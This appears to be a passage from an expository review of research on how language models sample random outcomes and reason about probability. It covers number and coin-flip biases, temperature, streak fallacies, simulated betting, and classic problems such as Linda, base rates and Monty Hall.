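Żatuchin did not rule out that some providers store answers and reuse them for identical prompts, which would produce repeats regardless of the model's probabilities. Stored answers could help explain why GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same ticket in 96% of calls under two of the wordings. They are less likely to explain the repeats from Grok 4.5, which gave 36 different tickets in 50 calls with one wording. When the prompt mentioned the lottery, Grok's most common ticket rose from 8% of its answers to 72%.

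### Temperature and reasoning

Raising the temperature did not solve the problem in two studies. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 2. Higher temperatures brought the answers somewhat closer to the target, but the models still failed every test. At temperatures up to 10, the answers still failed, and more and more of them were unusable. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemma 3 at four temperatures on 15 distributions. In independent calls, the two models passed one of 120 tests.

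In the small open-weight models tested by Ansari (2026) in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, nearly all of the bias was in the model's own probabilities. Little came from the software that makes the draw, which often discards the least likely tokens first. Ansari calculated the probability of every possible answer instead of collecting samples. Each number's probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that spell it and the probability that the model stops there. Without the stopping probability, an answer of 17 would count partly as an answer of 1. Discarding unlikely tokens typically changed the distribution by only 3.5 percentage points.

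Reasoning before answering can help, but it does not solve the problem either. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time Gu and colleagues asked it for a number from 1 to 100. With reasoning on, its answers varied more but were still far from evenly distributed. The written reasoning usually describes the task correctly. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote that each number must have a probability of 1/100, mentioned two programming functions and a 100-sided die that could pick the number, and then gave 42 as an example value.

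Another Qwen model tried to calculate a random letter. It started from 1234, squared it, took some digits from the middle and converted them into the letter m. This procedure is deterministic, so the letter can be no more random than the starting number, and a model that usually starts from 1234 will usually end at m.

Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes gave a different answer from the one in its reasoning, as it also did when it could see its earlier draws. The published reasoning is a summary, so the mismatch could be an error in the summary.

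### Describing 70/30 and choosing 70/30

Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o explicit probabilities. In the simplest case, they told it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The model evidently used the percentages to identify the more likely option, then always chose it. In another prompt, they asked for 1 half the time and 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered 1 every time, which avoided the excluded numbers but didn't follow the even split.

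To measure such failures, Jang and colleagues use *total-variation distance*. For each possible answer, take the difference between its observed share and its target share, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the sum:

TV = ½ × (|1.00 − 0.70| + |0.00 − 0.30|) = 0.30.

The result is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. Here, 30 of every 100 As would have to become Bs. Halving is needed because each change corrects two errors, one A too many and one B too few. A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap.

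The distance depends on both the target and the model. A model that always gives the same answer is 0.30 from a 70/30 split, 0.50 from a fair coin and 0.80 from an even choice among five numbers. A model can also come close by luck. Llama 3.1 8B came within 0.02 of the 70/30 split but was 0.41 from a fair coin. It seems to have had a bias that happened to suit the 70/30 request.

GPT-4o's token scores show why temperature could not rescue it. For the 70/30 request, the score for A was 14.75 higher than the score for B. At a temperature of T, the odds of A against B are exp(14.75 / T). That is about 2.5 million to one at a temperature of 1, and still 1,600 to one at 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows. Getting 70/30 would take

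T = 14.75 / ln(7/3) ≈ 17,

at which point irrelevant tokens would swamp the answer. Without any stated percentages, the gap was only 6.5. Asking for B 30% of the time therefore made B much rarer.

Jang and colleagues then tried eight prompts on five targets, including the 70/30 split and a fair coin. Plain requests gave an average distance of 0.52. Telling the model how lopsided its past answers had been, naming the bias or showing it 20 examples in the right proportions made little difference. The best prompt, an instruction to work silently through the steps of a random draw, lowered the average to 0.43. A few individual results were much better, such as 0.11 for the fair coin with that prompt, but no prompt worked in every case.

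One of the eight prompts gave the model a correct algorithm, which was to write down a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o followed the rule in every call, but the numbers it wrote averaged 0.46 and never went above 0.65, so it always answered A. On other targets, it sometimes failed to follow the rule as well. When choosing evenly among five numbers, it gave the answer implied by its random number in only 37.5% of calls.

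When Jang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to *state* the distribution, the average distance fell to 0.03. Stating the distribution was more accurate than sampling from it, but the task was easy because the prompt already contained the target and the model mostly had to repeat it. The remaining error is about what one would expect from chance, since the test used an outside program to make 200 draws from the stated probabilities. It is harder to describe a distribution that the prompt doesn't give, such as the public's answers to a survey question. Descriptions of these were much less accurate, but still more accurate than sampling.

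Asking for a list of 20 values in one answer also gave a distance of 0.03. GPT-4o wrote nearly the same list in nearly the same order each time, although each list looks like a sample. For a fair coin, it mostly alternated between heads and tails. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to a single value, the distance for the 70/30 split went back to 0.30. With a list, the model can describe the proportions by writing each value the right number of times.

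The newer models in Jang and colleagues' tests showed the same gap, although GPT-5.4 came fairly close to 70/30, giving its usual answer in 77% of calls. More recent reasoning models can still fail badly. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told models to choose "participate" at random with probability 1/3. With no identifying number to base the choice on, GPT-6 Sol chose "participate" in 3% of its answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash in none.

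### Are the favourites human?

GPT-4o shares people's preference for 7 and for heads. Its preference for heads is also similar in size: it answered heads in 85% of calls, and about 80% of people start an imagined sequence of coin flips with heads. But this similarity depends on the prompt's wording. In another of Jang and colleagues' tests, which also asked for a fair coin, the model gave one side in 97.5% of calls.

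GPT-4o chooses 7 far more often than people do. The human figure of 28.4% comes from 1,770 people in four studies, which the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka pooled. It implies a distance of at least 0.18 from an even spread over ten digits, and the 33% in YouGov's survey implies at least 0.23. For GPT-4o, which chose 7 97% of the time, the distance is 0.87. The questions also differed. Kubovy and Psotka asked for the first digit that came to mind, while Jang and colleagues asked for a uniformly random number. If anything, that difference should have made the model's answers more even than people's.

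As with the coin flips, some of this difference may come from comparing one model with many people, but researchers can also compare many people with many models. Ansari tested post-trained models from several developers, most of them with two prompt formats, and 7 was the likeliest number from 1 to 10 in 28 of 33 cases. Many of these models are close relatives, so they are not 33 separate opinions. Still, models seem to agree on 7 far more than people do. (Base models also tend to favour 7, but only mildly.)

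People and models may also choose 7 for different reasons. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people settle on 7 by elimination. The digits 0 and 1 are endpoints, 5 is the traditional midpoint, and every other digit except 7 is even or a multiple of 3. Ansari checked whether models avoid the same kinds of numbers, using ranges from 1–5 up to 1–100. The post-trained models almost never chose the first or last number in a range. Most of them favored odd numbers when choosing from 1 to 100, but not consistently in shorter ranges. They hardly avoided midpoints, and their usual answer from 1 to 5 was the midpoint, 3. It was impossible to tell whether they avoided multiples of 3 or favored primes, because the two produce almost the same pattern in these ranges.

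The models also avoided round numbers, particularly multiples of 10, a pattern that Kubovy and Psotka's explanation does not cover. People may well do the same when they choose from 1 to 100, but Ansari had no human data for ranges that long. The closest human figures are for single decades, such as the preference for 27 in the twenties. In the seventies, only 15.5% of 139 people chose 77, which Kubovy and Psotka thought looked too obvious.

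This leaves no human figure to compare with 42, the models' most common favourite from 1 to 100 in Ansari's tests. Gu and colleagues suggest that models prefer 42 because it appears often in their training text, which is plausible because the number is a running joke among programmers and readers of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. But people who write 42 as a joke are not trying to be random, so if Gu and colleagues are right, the preference comes from human text without reflecting a human misconception about chance.

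## Do models misread streaks?

The gambler's fallacy and the hot-hand fallacy are mistaken expectations about what comes next. A person can favour the number 7 without believing anything false about chance, so tests for number preferences can't detect these fallacies. Researchers have looked for them in language models by asking directly about the next flip of a fair coin, reading the probabilities a model gives to heads and tails after a series of flips, and letting the model bet. They often use the same names for the results of all three tests, although a model can do well on one and badly on another.

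### When a streak is evidence

If a coin is certainly fair, a streak is no evidence about the next flip, so the chance of another head after nine in a row is still one half. If the coin might be biased, the streak is evidence of a bias toward heads, and heads becomes the better guess.

The standard calculation of how much better starts from complete ignorance. Let θ be the coin's chance of heads, and treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first flip, an assumption that statisticians call a *uniform prior*. After h heads and t tails, Bayes' rule weights each value of θ by θ^h × (1 − θ)^t, the probability that such a coin would produce those flips in that order. The chance of heads on the next flip is the average of θ under these weights:

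∫ θ^(h+1) (1 − θ)^t dθ / ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t dθ = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2).

The denominator is the number of flips plus two. After 8 heads in 10 flips, the chance of another head is 9/12, or 0.75. After 9 heads in a row, it is 10/11, or about 0.91. The formula uses only the total numbers of heads and tails, so their order doesn't matter.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. Suppose someone is as confident that a coin is fair as if they had already seen 1,000 flips, half of them heads. Nine heads in a row would raise their estimate of the chance of heads from 50% to only 50.4% (509/1,009). A prior more like this one is probably appropriate for most real coins.

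Expecting more heads after a streak of heads can therefore be good reasoning if the coin may not be fair. Doubt about the coin's fairness can't justify expecting tails, because under both priors a streak of heads makes heads more likely. Expecting tails would require some other reason, such as the one that applies to cards, where the remaining cards become more likely if the dealer doesn't return drawn cards to the deck. So a model that leans towards heads after a streak has committed the hot-hand fallacy only if it had good reason to treat the coin as fair.

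### How wrong are people?

Researchers still disagree about how much people misread streaks. The case for the hot-hand fallacy rests largely on a 1985 basketball study, in which Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky compared players' success after hits with their success after misses. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018), Miller and Sanjurjo showed that this comparison is biased against finding a hot hand.

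An example with three flips of a fair coin shows why. For each of the eight possible sequences, we can calculate what share of the flips immediately after a head are also heads.

| Sequence | Flips after a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average over the six sequences that have a share is 2.5/6, or about 42%. Yet four of the eight flips after a head in the table are heads, exactly half. The average is low because it weights each sequence equally. HHH has two flips after a head, both heads, but it counts no more than HTT, which has only one, a tail.

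A player who scores equally often after hits and after misses has therefore done slightly better after hits than a coin would. The bias grows with the length of the streak and shrinks as the record gets longer. Once Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for it, the 1985 study's own shooting data pointed to a hot hand. The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Anyone who measures how often heads follows heads in each of many short answers and averages the results will find that even a fair coin seems to alternate too much.

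Hahn and Warren offered a partial defence of the gambler's fallacy in *Perceptions of Randomness* (2009). They argued that people see only short stretches of flips and remember only part of them. In 20 flips of a fair coin, HHHT appears at least once in 75% of sequences, but HHHH in only 48%. Both patterns appear equally often on average, but HHHH comes in clumps, since a run of five heads contains it twice, so more sequences have none. Someone who remembers only whether a pattern appeared will have seen HHHT in more sequences. This may explain why people expect a tail after three heads, even though a tail is no more likely on the next flip.

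Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, used a simple rule based on limited memory to generate coin flips. For a fair coin, the chance of tails on the next flip is one minus the share of tails among the last few. With a memory of five flips, four heads and one tail make the next tail 80% likely. Sequences from this rule resembled those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 more closely than fair flips did, even though the model could access the whole sequence. Bigelow and colleagues call the model's avoidance of long runs a gambler's fallacy bias. They found this bias in sequences the model generated, which doesn't establish how it would answer if asked about the next flip.

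### Asking outright

When researchers do ask, large models have given the right answer for some time. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put classic psychology questions to 12 models, 100 times each. In one question, they said that the last of 150 tosses of an unbiased coin had come up heads, and asked for the probability of tails on the next toss. The four largest recent models in the study, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, answered correctly every time. The models had to give the probability before the explanation, so they did not write out any reasoning first.

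This was an easy test, however, because the prompt called the coin unbiased and mentioned only one earlier head, which is hardly a streak. In the experiments by Benjamin and colleagues, people's estimates fell to between 32% and 37% only after nine heads in a row.

The same models were less consistent on three questions about sample size. These questions test for belief in the law of small numbers, which seems to underlie the gambler's fallacy. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

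| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next toss of the coin | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital problem | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Post office heights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Beads from two urns | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the post office question, 25 men register each day at one office and 100 at another, and the model must say which office has more days when the men average at least six feet tall. The correct answer is the smaller office, for the same reason as in the hospital problem. Llama 3 70B gave the usual human answer every time.

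The urn question describes two urns with the same proportions of red and green beads. The player chooses between drawing 9 times from an urn of 10 beads and 15 times from an urn of 100, returning each bead before the next draw. Fifteen draws are better for guessing the majority colour, because the size of the urn doesn't matter when the beads are returned. If 60% of the beads are red, the sample has a 79% chance of being mostly red after 15 draws and a 73% chance after 9. GPT-4 chose the small urn in all 100 calls.

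GPT-4 solved the famous hospital problem but failed a less famous, similar one, which suggests that it may have learned the answer to one puzzle and not the principle behind both. Three questions are too few to be sure. The answers also vary less than people's do. Tversky and Kahneman's students were divided over the hospital problem, whereas nearly every cell in the table is 0% or 100%.

Smaller and older models did worse overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered all ten questions about beliefs, including these four, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier.

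*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, does not test whether models misread streaks, although it includes "randomness misperception" among its 11 categories of bias and names the gambler's fallacy as an example. It tests the family of biases that contains the gambler's fallacy by showing models 100 pairs of chatbot answers, each in both orders, and checking whether the model prefers the same position whichever answer is there. GPT-4o-mini did so in 30% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B in 56% and Qwen2.5 72B in 66%.

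Huang and colleagues also cite a 2023 article by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski as having found the gambler's fallacy in GPT models that predicted sequences, but the experiments don't fit this description. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), which appears to be a preprint of that article, and a related paper by Hagendorff and Fabi, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), used two other kinds of test. One was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. The other consisted of questions with a false premise, such as where whales have their gills.

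Neither test asks for a prediction about random events. If these results apply to the gambler's fallacy, it too could disappear quickly in newer models. In Hagendorff and Fabi's tests, a late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 87% of 150 reflection problems, while GPT-4 solved about 99% of them.

*CogBias* cites a second paper, by Talboy and Fuller, for the finding that models reason poorly about sample size. But its reference list gives that paper the same title as one by Suzgun and colleagues on a different subject, so the claim is hard to check from the citation.

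### Reading the next-flip probabilities

A model that can correctly state that earlier flips don't change a fair coin's odds may still assign unequal probabilities to heads and tails after a sequence of flips. Researchers can check this by reading the probabilities the model gives to the next token.

Bigelow and colleagues did an early version of this with GPT-3.5. They showed it repeating patterns, such as heads-tails-tails over and over, and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced them. After only a few flips, the model was confident that the sequence was random. As the pattern continued, it abruptly became confident that the sequence was not random.

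The evidence roughly justifies an abrupt switch. The probability that a fair coin produces a particular continuation halves with every flip, while an algorithm that repeats a pattern produces its continuation for certain. The odds in favour of the algorithm therefore double with each flip that fits the pattern. Moving from 9 to 1 against the algorithm to 9 to 1 in favour of it means multiplying the odds by 81, which takes between six and seven flips. The right moment to switch depends on how likely a repeating pattern was in the first place.

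The same shift occurred when GPT-3.5 had to continue the sequence itself. Only three of the 64 possible six-flip continuations fit a repeating pattern of three flips, one for each point where the pattern can start. One version of the model at first gave these continuations little probability and wrote flips that looked random. After enough repetitions of the pattern, it gave them nearly all the probability, even when the prompt described the flips as coming from a weighted coin. An older version changed more gradually and never gave them as much probability. Both versions are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that the flips a model is given can override the prompt's description of their source.

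Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found something similar in small open-weight models. They first measured the models' predictions with no earlier flips in the prompt, using 50 openings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favoured heads. Stating how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on base models, which kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. It affected post-trained models more, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

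Example flips worked better than descriptions. Three flips brought Llama 3.1 8B's predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, and more flips helped further, though a gap remained after 100. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from poor starting expectations and that the models then update broadly as Bayes' rule requires.

They also tested how much weight the models give to older flips, using a coin that came up heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. The formula (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) counts every flip equally, so it reacts slowly to such a change. The models reacted faster. Their predictions fitted a rule that multiplies the running counts of heads and tails by a number γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new flip, so that older flips gradually count for less.

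Fading older flips is sensible if the coin might change, but for a stable coin it gives recent streaks too much influence. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the flips have been balanced for a long time. Five heads in a row then raise the predicted chance of heads to about 70%. Someone who started from a uniform prior and weighted every flip equally would predict only 52% after 100 balanced flips and the same five heads. A model can therefore handle each new flip reasonably and still overestimate the chance that a streak will continue, as people do in the hot-hand fallacy.

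Larger models don't necessarily come closer to the right answer. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 flips of coins that had a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. After each flip, they asked the model to predict the next one and recorded the probability it gave to "heads". They asked each question twice, with the two options swapped, to cancel out any preference for a position. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly, but their predictions frequently moved towards 0% or 100% when the formula for the right answer gave a value far from both.

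Samanta and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but they asked for a prediction rather than a probability, so there is another possible explanation. If a coin comes up heads 75% of the time, the best strategy is to predict heads on every flip, which is right 75% of the time. Predicting heads on 75% of flips, chosen at random, would be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A model that had identified the coin's bias perfectly and always gave the best prediction would therefore look badly overconfident on this measure. GPT-4o did much the same with Jang and colleagues' 70/30 request. Asking the larger models for the chance of heads as a percentage would help separate the two explanations.

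The smaller models could also give visibly different predictions for the same flips depending on whether the flips arrived one message at a time or all in one prompt. Part of their error must therefore come from how they handle conversations rather than from a misconception about chance.

Coin flips are not the only data in which models can see too much of a streak. Bini and colleagues showed models charts of 40 numbers and asked them to forecast the next ones. Each number followed the rule

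x(t) = μ + ρ × x(t−1) + a random shock,

where μ is a constant and ρ measures how much of the last value carries over. When ρ is 0, the values are independent, and when it is close to 1, high and low stretches last a long time. The forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash implied a higher ρ than the true one, so these models expected stretches to last longer than they really do. People make the same error. The forecasts of the larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the true value.

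In the coin experiments, the models' predictions generally moved towards the side that had come up more often, which is the opposite of the gambler's fallacy. When models write their own sequences, however, they usually switch sides too often. The most likely reason for the difference is that an instruction to be random calls for text that looks random, while a lopsided list of flips gives the model a pattern to continue.

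The contrast doesn't rule out that models misread streaks, because neither kind of test matches the one people fail. The outright question involved a fair coin but no streak. In the prediction experiments, the model saw streaks but had to infer the coin's bias from the flips, so predicting that a streak would continue was often correct. To compare models with people directly, researchers could show a model nine heads from a coin that the prompt describes as fair and read its probabilities for the tenth flip.

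### Watching a model bet

Bets are harder to interpret than answers because they depend on what the bettor wants as well as what the bettor expects. Bini and colleagues offered their models a 50:50 bet to win $110 or lose $100, which is worth $5 on average. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B accepted every time. Claude 3 Opus refused in 66% of calls and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 88%. Most people refuse too. All four models had answered the coin question perfectly, and the odds of the bet were stated, so the refusals are much more likely to reflect a dislike of losses, learned or imitated, than a mistake about probability.

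In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues had models including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash play a simulated slot machine. Each spin had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so every dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, regardless of earlier spins. The models could stop at any time. They went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose how much to bet than when the stake was fixed. Lee and colleagues also report signs of the gambler's fallacy, loss chasing and an *illusion of control*, the belief that a strategy can influence a random outcome.

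Bankruptcy is only weak evidence that a model misreads streaks. Continuing to play loses money on average whatever the past results, and a player who makes bigger bets will tend to run out sooner even if they ignore those results. Changes in bet size are better evidence, but they can also come from changes in the player's balance. Someone who always stakes a tenth of their money will bet $10 out of $100, then $12 after a win or $9 after a loss. Their bets rise during winning streaks and fall during losing streaks even if they have no beliefs about luck. A cleaner test would give the model the same balance after different histories and compare its next bets.

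A model's stated reasons are not enough to show whether it misreads streaks. If a model writes that a win is due and then doubles its stake, the sentence may well have contributed to the bet. But human writing about slot machines contains both reckless bets and talk of luck, so a model imitating a gambler could produce the two together without either causing the other. A reason given after the bet cannot have influenced it. A model can also state the correct principle and fail to follow it, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro described its earlier draws as irrelevant and then avoided repeating them.

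Lee and colleagues identified internal features that pushed a model towards riskier or safer play. These features are better evidence of what causes the bets than the models' explanations are, but a general tendency towards risk is not a belief about streaks. To test for that belief directly, researchers could edit the model's reasoning before it bets, replacing "a win is due" with "each spin is independent" while leaving the balance and the history unchanged. If the bet stayed the same, the talk of luck was probably just part of the role the model was playing.

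## Do models fall for the classic probability problems?

Writing out the steps should help a model more with the Linda problem, the disease test and Monty Hall than with simulating fair coin flips. But many textbooks and websites explain the traps in these three problems. A model can answer correctly by remembering an explanation instead of reasoning, so a correct answer to the original version is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

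### Early models

When Binz and Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the Linda problem, it gave the usual human answer. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi write in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) that GPT-3 often did as well as people or better in those experiments, but that small changes in wording could make it do much worse. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski found that on puzzles like the bat and the ball, OpenAI's smallest models mostly gave odd answers, while late versions of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answers.

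Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models from 2023 or earlier 12 reasoning tasks, including the Linda, Monty Hall and hospital problems, ten times each. Every model made typical human errors less often than other mistakes. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7% of its answers, but these were only about a third of its mistakes.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi defined human-like errors fairly strictly. On the Monty Hall problem, Llama 2 7B wrote that staying loses the car and switching wins it, then concluded that the choice doesn't matter. Most people also think it doesn't matter, but the researchers did not count this as a human-like error because the reasoning was nonsense. Counting only final answers would probably have made the models look more human.

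Recent models usually get the original problems right. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) repeated classic tests and did not find the errors that earlier studies had reported.

### Base rates

Current models also show little base-rate neglect when a problem states the numbers plainly. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote 24 new scenarios with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% and two levels of test accuracy. Half of the prompts gave probabilities, and half gave counts out of 10,000.

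The right answers are easiest to see in odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the test by the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate. With rates of 90% and 10%, the multiplier is 9. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which become 9 to 9, or 50%. In the same way, 1% becomes 8.3% and 30% becomes 79.4%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log(hit rate / false-positive rate).

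On this scale, correct answers rise one for one with the base rate, so their slope is 1. Someone who ignored the base rate would give the same answer all three times, which would make the slope 0.

Jhang tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they gave a single direct answer, their slopes were close to 1 and their errors were small. They could write out the calculation first, since only the last line had to contain the answer. They did so well in a trial run that Jhang dropped the planned tests for base-rate neglect. Because the models made so little error, the experiment can't show whether counts help them as they help people.

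Jhang's results varied much more on problems told as stories. Most of these tests used other models with reasoning turned off, and some asked for answers on unusual scales, such as 0 to 7 or 0 to 13. When the models gave a single estimate, GPT-4o-mini was off by 16 percentage points on average and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 by 24. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was off by less than a tenth of a point.

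Both experiments tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off. Its answers were close to correct when the numbers were laid out plainly, but were off by 26 points on the stories. The unusual scales can't explain this, because the error was even larger, 37 points, on the ordinary scale from 0 to 100. However, there were only eight stories.

On that ordinary scale, across several answer formats, 44% of Qwen3-8B's answers to the stories matched one of the percentages in the text. Jhang's count combines answers that match the hit rate, which is the typical human error, with answers that match the base rate, which is the opposite error of ignoring the test. It therefore doesn't show how many answers repeated the human error. Much of the error probably comes from skipping the calculation. In a later experiment, four models, including Qwen3-8B, missed by 5.1 points on average when they answered directly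 and by 0.8 points when Jhang asked them to work through the arithmetic.

### Base rates about people

Some base rates are socially awkward to use. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a task that 294 people had done in a 2019 study. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, then estimates it again after being told that one of the two has performed surgery. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second estimate should have been, given the model's other answers.

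People came close to this figure on average, and so did both models. But in at least 99% of trials, the models said that 0% of nurses perform surgery. Suppose a model gives the man a probability p of being the doctor and thinks a share d of doctors perform surgery. If the man has performed surgery, the chance that he is the doctor is

d × p / (d × p + 0 × (1 − p)) = 1.

The result is 100% for any p above zero. A model that ignored the base rate would therefore have passed the test, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether these two models neglect base rates. People's answers are more informative because many people thought that some nurses perform surgery.

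In another experiment, the models first made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then rated "Person X", who hears that a man and a woman have each performed surgery and says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. The 348 people in the original study rated this statement slightly negatively, with medians of 3 to 4 on seven-point scales for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale, and Claude's was 1.

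Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models had just used the same kind of reasoning, but the models' own numbers make that less clear. If nurses never perform surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, so Person X is wrong and rating the statement as inaccurate would be consistent. The charge of hypocrisy fits people better, because the base rate still matters for anyone who thinks some nurses perform surgery.

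The models' disapproval was stronger than people's and also varied less by occupation. People judged similar statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers less harshly, while both models condemned them all. The models probably learned a norm against stereotyping rather than a mistake about probability.

Two studies of newer models also found them more rigid than people. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on judgements about an effect with two possible causes. Most models followed the stated rules more strictly than people, who seemed to allow for unmentioned causes. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 25 to 30 people judged how likely each of 210 everyday conclusions was. Their answers varied, but eight reasoning models did not reproduce that variation.

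### Conjunctions

GPT-5 still makes conjunction errors, but far fewer than people do. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used a survey in which Americans estimated how likely candidates were to win various states, and pairs of states, in the 2020 presidential election. GPT-5 answered the same questions in the role of 553 of the participants, based on their age, gender, education and home state. People broke the conjunction rule in 58.5% of their judgements about pairs, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. People rated the pair as more likely than both of its parts, rather than just one, in 37% of their errors, compared with 0.5% of GPT-5's.

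GPT-5's own rate may be even lower, because the instructions asked for first impressions and the model was playing a voter. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models broke the conjunction rule on 0% to 10% of the English items.

A specialised model did much worse once the wording changed. Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, is a "System One" model, named after fast, intuitive thinking. It chooses among listed options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 calls with the original description. When they edited the description but kept the same kind of choice, Jev was wrong in all 500 calls and gave the correct option a probability of less than 3%.

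The 500 calls per version all used the same text, so they add little to what a few calls would have shown. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios, and Jev was wrong in 54% of 15,000 answers. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. On two scenarios, reversing the order of the options moved its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Jev erred in the same direction as people do, but if it believed that detailed stories are more probable, the order of the options would not affect its answers this much.

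Editing a problem did not always lead Jev to a wrong answer, either. Jev was right every time on three adapted reflection puzzles, including one that turned a question about overtaking in a race into one about cycling. Its failure may also be weak evidence about models that can reason in writing before they answer.

### Disguised problems

Avena and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of whether models depend on familiar wording. They tested eight models from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without reasoning. These 16 versions averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best on the counterintuitive problems, at 84%. Reasoning usually helped on these problems but made little difference on the textbook exercises.

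Some of the 20 problems are famous ones in disguise. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *Counterintuitive Problems in Discrete Probability*, turn Linda into a dog called Hercules, who might be "a bad dog" or "a bad but well-groomed dog". In a base-rate problem, a blindfolded man picks an apple from a basket of 54 red and 6 green ones. He can tell the colours apart by touch with 85% accuracy, and he says that this one is green. The chance that he is right is only

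0.85 × 6 / (0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 54) = 17/44, or 39%.

The models solved nearly all the well-known problems, but their performance fell by over 20% on average when Avena and colleagues disguised the problems. This dependence on surface features, such as names or familiar phrases, is called *token bias*. Jiang and colleagues introduced the term in 2024, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). They changed names and other details in conjunction problems and logic puzzles while keeping the logic the same.

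To check whether such a change matters, they used a test that counts only pairs in which the model solves one version and not the other. Suppose the model solves only the original in 15 pairs and only the altered version in 5. If the wording made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

The drop that Avena and colleagues found only roughly measures how much the models rely on recall. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle despite the disguise, so a better disguise might have lowered their scores further. But a longer and stranger story is also harder to read, which could lower the score of even a model that doesn't rely on recall.

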